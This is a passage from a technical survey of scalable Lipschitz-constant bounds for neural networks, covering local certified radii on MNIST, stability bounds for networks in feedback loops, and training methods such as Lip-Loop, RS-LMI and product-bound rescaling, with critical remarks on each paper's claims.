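For the smallest balls, the Local-Acc and Local-Fast bounds match the gradient norm to all printed digits, so they are essentially exact. The 60-layer network behaved the same way, and its Local-Acc bound dropped from 9.3 · 10¹¹ to 0.000029 as the radius shrank from 1/5 to 1/25.

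The paper describes the bounds as falling steadily, but Local-Acc's bound for 30 layers rises slightly when the radius shrinks from 1/125 to 1/625. Such increases can occur because the method chooses multipliers greedily. The tighter bound from the larger ball can be used instead, since it also holds for every smaller ball inside it.

The Local-CF bound never gets close to the gradient norm. While some neurons can still switch, the widened slope intervals explain why it is loose. Once no neuron can switch, merging the linear layers should make all three variants exact. The other two variants match the gradient norm exactly on the smallest ball, which suggests that the network was already linear there, so the Local-CF runs may have left out the merging step.

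### Certified radii on MNIST

Xu and Sivaranjani also trained two MNIST classifiers with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons, one normally and the other with a penalty on the size of its Jacobian. They then used Local-Fast to bound the Lipschitz constant around 20 sampled images.

For balls of radius 1/2, the normal network's bound was 78.71 around every image. The bounds were around 72 at radius 1/16 and between 14.6 and 21.1 at radius 1/256. For the regularized network, the bounds fell from 59.96 at radius 1/2 to between 5.5 and 9.7 at radius 1/256.

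A local bound certifies only perturbations that stay inside its ball, so the certified radius is the smaller of the ball's radius ε and the usual m/(√2·L(ε)), where L(ε) is the bound for that ball and m is the score gap. A small ball gives a low L(ε) but also limits the certified radius, so Xu and Sivaranjani tried eight values of ε for each image and kept the largest certified radius.

For the regularized network, the average certified radius was 0.0122, 6.1 times the average from the product bound. Most of this gain does not depend on the region. Local-Fast's bound at radius 1/2 is already a factor of 3.9 below the product bound of 236.4, and a smaller ball tightens it by only another factor of about 1.6.

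The certified perturbations are also very small. A change of length 0.0122 is about three grey levels out of 255 in a single pixel. On the same network, an attack with perturbations of length up to 1/2, about 40 times as long, failed only 4.25% of the time. An unsuccessful attack doesn't prove a prediction is safe, but the gap suggests the certificates are still far from tight.

### The cost of certifying many regions

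Each new ball requires a new computation. At the speed measured for the network with 60 layers of 100 neurons, Local-Fast would take about 32 days to certify 10,000 inputs with one ball each. Local-CF would take less than six hours, but it loses most of the tightness gained by restricting the input region.

Tighter ranges might help more than better multipliers. The algorithm derives its ranges only from its own Lipschitz estimates, so an overestimate in an early layer widens the slope intervals in all later layers. Intersecting these ranges with valid ranges from another method would keep the bound valid and could stop this widening, but the paper doesn't test this.

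*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), instead bounds the entries of the Jacobian by passing linear bounds through the network. It then tightens the result with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. According to the paper, the results are comparable to those of exact methods on tiny networks, and the method scales to much larger practical models than earlier ones. Xu and Sivaranjani cite this work but did not include it in their experiments, so it is unclear whether it or ECLipsE-Gen-Local gives tighter bounds for the same region and computing time.

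## Using scalable bounds in feedback control and in training

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 use scalable Lipschitz bounds, one to study feedback loops and two to train networks. The control method's certificates are as rigorous as those of the full semidefinite program. One training method relies on random projections, and its published values are not proven bounds. The other trains networks under the product bound, which was at most 10% too high for one MNIST classifier.

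### A neural network in a feedback loop

In their 2026 paper on feedback systems, Wang and colleagues study a linear system that sends its state to a neural network and receives the network's output. The loop can also contain an uncertain component, such as a thruster whose force may be off by 5%. They aim to bound the *incremental gain*, which limits how far two runs of the loop can drift apart when they receive different disturbances. Comparing two runs cancels the network's biases, which could otherwise shift the loop's equilibrium or remove it.

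The simplest test, the *small-gain condition*, replaces the network with its Lipschitz bound. This leaves out the direction in which the network pushes the system. Consider the loop

x_{k+1} = ½x_k − ReLU(x_k).

If two states differ by Δ, the next two differ by (½ − s)Δ for some slope s between 0 and 1, so the difference at least halves at every step. The small-gain condition uses only the fact that the ReLU term changes by at most |Δ|, in either direction. It therefore bounds the next difference only by 1.5|Δ|, which is too weak to prove that the two runs converge.

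The full semidefinite program keeps the slope inequality of every neuron and proves convergence in this example. But for a deep network, the program's matrix has a row for every neuron, as in LipSDP.

### Splitting the stability condition

The rest of the loop interacts with the network only through the network's input and output. Let ξ contain the system's state, the disturbance and the output of the uncertain component, and let w be the network's output. Wang and colleagues prove that the full condition is equivalent to two smaller ones, linked by matrices Y_1, Y_2 and Y_3:

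- The slope inequalities must prove that Δξᵀ Y_1 Δξ + 2Δξᵀ Y_3 Δw + Δwᵀ Y_2 Δw ≤ 0 for every pair of network inputs.
- The rest of the loop must meet the gain bound when combined with any component that satisfies this inequality.

Setting Y_1 = −I, Y_2 = I/L² and Y_3 = 0 turns the inequality into the small-gain condition ‖Δw‖ ≤ L‖Δξ‖. Other choices of Y_1 weight some input directions more than others. Y_3 describes whether the output moves with or against the input, information missing from the small-gain test in the example.

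The first condition still contains the whole network. To shrink it, the method takes the multipliers for all layers except the last from either ECLipsE, LipDiff or a closed-form rule. A recursion like ECLipsE's then reduces these layers to a few small matrices, leaving a constraint with rows only for ξ and the last two layers. In the simplest test, this constraint has about 100 rows instead of 5,000 for a network with 100 layers of 50 neurons.

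The algorithm then alternates between improving Y_2 and Y_3 with Y_1 fixed and improving Y_1 with Y_2 and Y_3 fixed, for up to ten rounds. If it succeeds, the result is a feasible point of the full program, so the guarantee is deterministic apart from solver tolerance. If it fails, it returns "unknown", because a different choice of multipliers might still work.

Even the full condition doesn't guarantee that the system settles at a fixed point. Wang and colleagues construct a loop with a time-varying component in which any two runs converge to each other, but neither settles at a fixed point.

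### Gain bounds for deep networks and a docking spacecraft

The tests ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Two used artificial systems, with one or five state variables and 50 neurons per network layer. The third used the spacecraft docking controller from the earlier comparison of closed-form rules, whose network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The table shows bounds on the incremental gain, where lower is better.

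| System and network | Full program | Small gain, ECLipsE | Split, ECLipsE | Split, LipDiff | Split, ECLipsE-GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, 60 layers | 6.41 | 7.39 | 6.55 | 6.46 | 7.03 |
| One state, 100 layers | out of memory | 7.67 | 6.74 | 6.49 | 7.88 |
| One state, 5,000 layers | out of memory | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | out of memory | 6.92 |
| Five states, 60 layers | 7.68 | 10.58 | 7.90 | 7.75 | 8.54 |
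| Five states, 100 layers | out of memory | 10.81 | 8.18 | 7.98 | 8.75 |
| Five states, 5,000 layers | out of memory | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | out of memory | 7.72 |
| Docking | 1.15 | 1.96 | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.46 |

In the docking example, the small-gain bound with ECLipsE was 70% higher than the full program's bound. With the split condition, the bound was only 20% higher using ECLipsE and 7% higher using LipDiff. Even with the loosest estimator, the split condition gave a bound of 1.48, while the best small-gain bound was 1.79. Keeping the coupling between network and spacecraft therefore helped more than choosing a better Lipschitz estimator.

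The full program ran out of memory at 80 layers, or 4,000 neurons. A chordal version gave the same bounds and failed at the same depth. At 5,000 layers, or 250,000 neurons, only the closed-form rules finished.

Wang and colleagues plot computation times for narrower networks, with 20 neurons per layer and up to 120 layers. They report that the split method takes about as long as the small-gain test. But these times cover only a single check at the final gain value, not the search for that value, which takes repeated checks at successively lower gains.

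LipDiff gave the tightest split bounds up to 100 layers, although Xu and Sivaranjani had found its results useless on deep random networks. Its small-gain bounds were also lower than ECLipsE's at every depth up to 100 layers. LipDiff can therefore work on deep networks, but these results don't explain why it failed in the earlier tests.

### Optimizing weights and multipliers together

Training under LipSDP's constraint is harder than checking a finished network because the constraint contains products of weights and multipliers, so it is no longer convex when both can change. Pauli and colleagues had avoided this problem by fixing the multipliers in advance. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) introduces Lip-Loop, a method that uses a change of variables instead.

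Lip-Loop first splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder. For ReLU, the split is

ReLU(v) = v/2 + |v|/2.

Merging the linear part into the weights gives a new weight matrix Ñ. The remainder has slopes between −1 and 1. If Q contains the inverses of the multipliers, with ones for the network inputs, the semidefinite constraint is linear in Q and the product K = ÑQ. A solver can optimize Q and K together, and the weights are then Ñ = KQ⁻¹.

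Training as a whole remains nonconvex, because the loss depends on the original weights and the equation linking them to Ñ is nonlinear. The algorithm therefore alternates between gradient descent on the original weights and a semidefinite program for Q and K. It stops when the two sets of weights agree to within a tolerance. The certificate applies only to the weights from the semidefinite program, so proving a bound for the trained network requires a final LipSDP check.

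ul Abdeen and colleagues report these results on MNIST:

| Training method | Test accuracy | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 96.5% | 140.6 |
| Weight decay | 90.4% | 15.3 |
| LipSDP with fixed multipliers | 96.3% | 13.2 |
| Lip-Loop | 97.1% | 9.8 |
| RS-LMI | 97.8% | 10.3 |

Lip-Loop's bound is 26% lower than the bound from fixed multipliers, with slightly higher accuracy. But each round involves solving a semidefinite program for the whole network, and the researchers estimate that the computation required grows with the cube of the number of neurons. They developed RS-LMI for larger networks.

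### Does a random projection preserve the certificate?

RS-LMI replaces the joint constraint with a separate one for each layer:

τ_k I − W_kᵀ W_k ⪰ 0.

The smallest possible τ_k is σ_max(W_k)², so multiplying the values √τ_k gives the product bound. For the toy network, the product bound is 4.47 and the LipSDP-Neuron bound is 2.83, which contradicts the paper's stated theorem that the product bound equals the LipSDP bound. RS-LMI therefore loses LipSDP's extra tightness before it uses any random projection.

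To reduce the computation further, RS-LMI draws a random matrix G_k with m columns, far fewer than the layer has inputs, and imposes only

G_kᵀ (τ_k I − W_kᵀ W_k) G_k ⪰ 0.

This checks that ‖W_k v‖² ≤ τ_k‖v‖² only for linear combinations v of the columns of G_k, so other vectors can violate the inequality. For the toy network's first layer, diag(2, 1), suppose the only column is (1, 1). Then τ = 2.5 passes the test and gives a norm of 1.58, although the true norm is 2.

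The error can be much larger in high dimensions. If one singular value dominates a layer with 784 inputs, a random subspace of dimension 50 captures about 6% of its square on average. Unless the largest singular value is repeated many times, a random subspace almost never contains a direction that the layer stretches fully, so the smallest τ_k that passes is almost always too low.

ul Abdeen and colleagues claim a probabilistic guarantee. They say that √τ_k is at least the norm of W_k "with high probability" after training and that the product is then a valid global certificate. For support, they cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which concerns how well random projections preserve the lengths of vectors. They don't give a proof, a value for m or a probability of failure.

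A guarantee of this kind is possible for fixed weights. Unlike the constraint above, RS-LMI's training penalty compares G_kᵀW_kᵀW_kG_k with τ_kI. The largest eigenvalue of G_kᵀW_kᵀW_kG_k is at least σ_max(W_k)² · ‖G_kᵀu‖², where u is the unit input direction that W_k stretches most. If the entries of G_k are independent of each other and of the weights, with mean 0 and variance 1/m, then ‖G_kᵀu‖² averages 1, and for m = 50 it falls below 0.59 in fewer than 1% of draws. Dividing the eigenvalue by 0.59 would therefore give an upper bound on σ_max(W_k)² with 99% probability.

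But RS-LMI draws G_k once and then trains the weights against it, so the weights are no longer independent of G_k. Training can make W_k large in directions perpendicular to every column of G_k, where the penalty is zero. The penalty is also soft, so the final weights may violate even the projected constraint.

Drawing a new G_k after training would restore the probabilistic argument. It would be even simpler to compute an upper bound on each final matrix's largest singular value, which gives a deterministic product bound for a feedforward network. Without one of these checks, the published RS-LMI values are only empirical estimates. Their similarity to Lip-Loop's values doesn't confirm them, because the two methods trained different networks.

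RS-LMI still uses much less memory than LipDiff. For a CIFAR-10 network with 83% accuracy, the reported values were 13.58 with RS-LMI, using 0.24 GB, and 14.82 with LipDiff, using 60 GB. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, they were 65,464 with RS-LMI, after 26 minutes and using 5.4 GB, and 52,546 with LipDiff, after more than eight hours and using 117 GB.

These comparisons don't show which method gives tighter estimates. LipDiff's CIFAR-10 result matches the value published earlier for a network that LipDiff did not train, whereas RS-LMI penalizes large weights during training. ResNet-18 has skip connections, which the layer-by-layer theorem does not cover, and the paper doesn't explain how it accounts for them.

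### Rescaling neurons to tighten the product bound

If the product bound is the one a method can prove, it makes sense to tighten it directly. In *Demystifying Lipschitz verification*, Kuang, Xu, Sivaranjani and colleagues (2026) argue that doing so can achieve much of what semidefinite programs do. The paper has also appeared as *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*.

Their first method works on trained networks. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number changes the product bound but not the function the network computes. In the toy network, halving the first neuron's input weights and doubling its output weight gives W_1 = I and W_2 = (2 2). The product bound falls from 4.47 to √8 ≈ 2.83, which is the network's exact Lipschitz constant.

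Kuang and colleagues used an optimizer to find good scales for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The bounds were:

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | – |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in about a tenth of the time. The speed difference may be smaller with another solver. Kuang and colleagues ran ECLipsE with SCS at a very strict tolerance, while Xu and Sivaranjani's own code took only 36 seconds for a network with 20 layers of 100 neurons.

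LipSDP-Neuron gives the same bound for every such rescaling, so its bound is never looser than the best rescaled product bound. For ReLU networks, one can also run ECLipsE-Fast after rescaling, which gives a bound at least as tight as the rescaled product bound.

### Training under the product bound

The second method adds a multiple of the product bound to the training loss. Kuang and colleagues tested it on networks that apply both cosine and sine to each neuron's input. To see how tight the product bound was, they searched for pairs of inputs with a large ratio of output distance to input distance. The table shows results for MNIST and Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements.

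| Dataset | Penalty weight | Test accuracy | Product bound | Largest ratio found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0 | 93.3% | 179.21 | 105.74 |
| Iris | 0.01 | 96.7% | 5.84 | 5.84 |
| MNIST | 0 | 98.3% | 187.32 | 58.99 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 98.6% | 5.69 | 5.18 |

The penalty reduced the true Lipschitz constant as well as the bound, since both penalized networks have bounds far below the ratios found for the unpenalized ones. It also made the MNIST classifier more robust. When an attacker could change each image by a distance of up to 1/2, the error rate was 4.9% with the penalty and 13.0% without it.

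The tightness probably arises because the penalty depends only on each matrix's largest singular value. Training can raise the smaller ones close to the largest without increasing the penalty, and the measured singular values did cluster in this way. Each layer then stretches most directions by nearly the same factor, so it matters less whether the leading directions of successive layers line up.

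The pair (cos z, sin z) also helps because it moves around a circle at constant speed as z changes, unlike a ReLU neuron, which is flat when it is off. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for one hidden layer of these pairs with as many neurons as inputs, the product bound is too high by at most a factor of √2·κ(W), where κ(W) is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the first weight matrix W.

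### Comparison with semidefinite layers

Another way to train with a guarantee is to build layers that satisfy a Lipschitz bound for any parameter values. Sandwich and SLL layers do this using semidefinite constraints. Kuang and colleagues compared them with product-bound training on autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. All the networks had a certified Lipschitz bound of at most 1. The table shows results for MNIST with 128 neurons in each hidden layer, with PCA, a standard linear compression method, as a reference.

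| Method | Test error per pixel (× 10⁻³) | Certified bound | Largest ratio found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 7.58 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| SLL | 4.21 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| ReLU, product bound | 5.89 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Cosine and sine, product bound | 3.36 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| PCA | 4.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cosine–sine network had the lowest error at all five widths tested. With ReLU, product-bound training beat Sandwich but not SLL. This comparison is limited because each network learned its own norm for measuring distance. A bound of 1 in that norm can correspond to a much larger Euclidean bound, so the networks don't all satisfy the same constraint.

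The certified bounds have also not been shown to be tight here. Across the five widths, they were up to 1.9 times the largest ratio found for the cosine–sine networks and up to 4 times for the ReLU networks. The search may have missed pairs with larger ratios, so the real gaps could be smaller.

### When the larger program still matters

The product bound has strong advantages for someone who can choose the activation and train from scratch. It needs no semidefinite solver and can be proved from an upper estimate of each trained weight matrix's norm. The penalized MNIST classifier's bound of 5.69 holds for all inputs, while ECLipsE-Gen-Local gave bounds between 5.5 and 9.7 for another MNIST classifier in balls of radius 1/256. Semidefinite bounds also have gaps that better optimization can't close. Kuang and colleagues construct two ReLU networks with d neurons that differ only in their biases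 and have Lipschitz constants of 0 and d/2. LipSDP ignores biases, so it gives both networks the same bound, which must be at least d/2.

The case for semidefinite methods is strongest for networks that are already trained. Rescaling closed only about half the gap to ECLipsE on the MNIST network, and ReLU networks trained under the product bound may still have loose certificates. The cosine–sine results also come from a setting that suits the product bound. With slopes between −1 and 1 and one multiplier per layer, LipSDP's bound equals the product bound, so the semidefinite program has less room to improve on it. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested modern architectures or realistically difficult problems.

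In feedback control, even an exact Lipschitz constant may not be enough, as the loop with a single ReLU shows.
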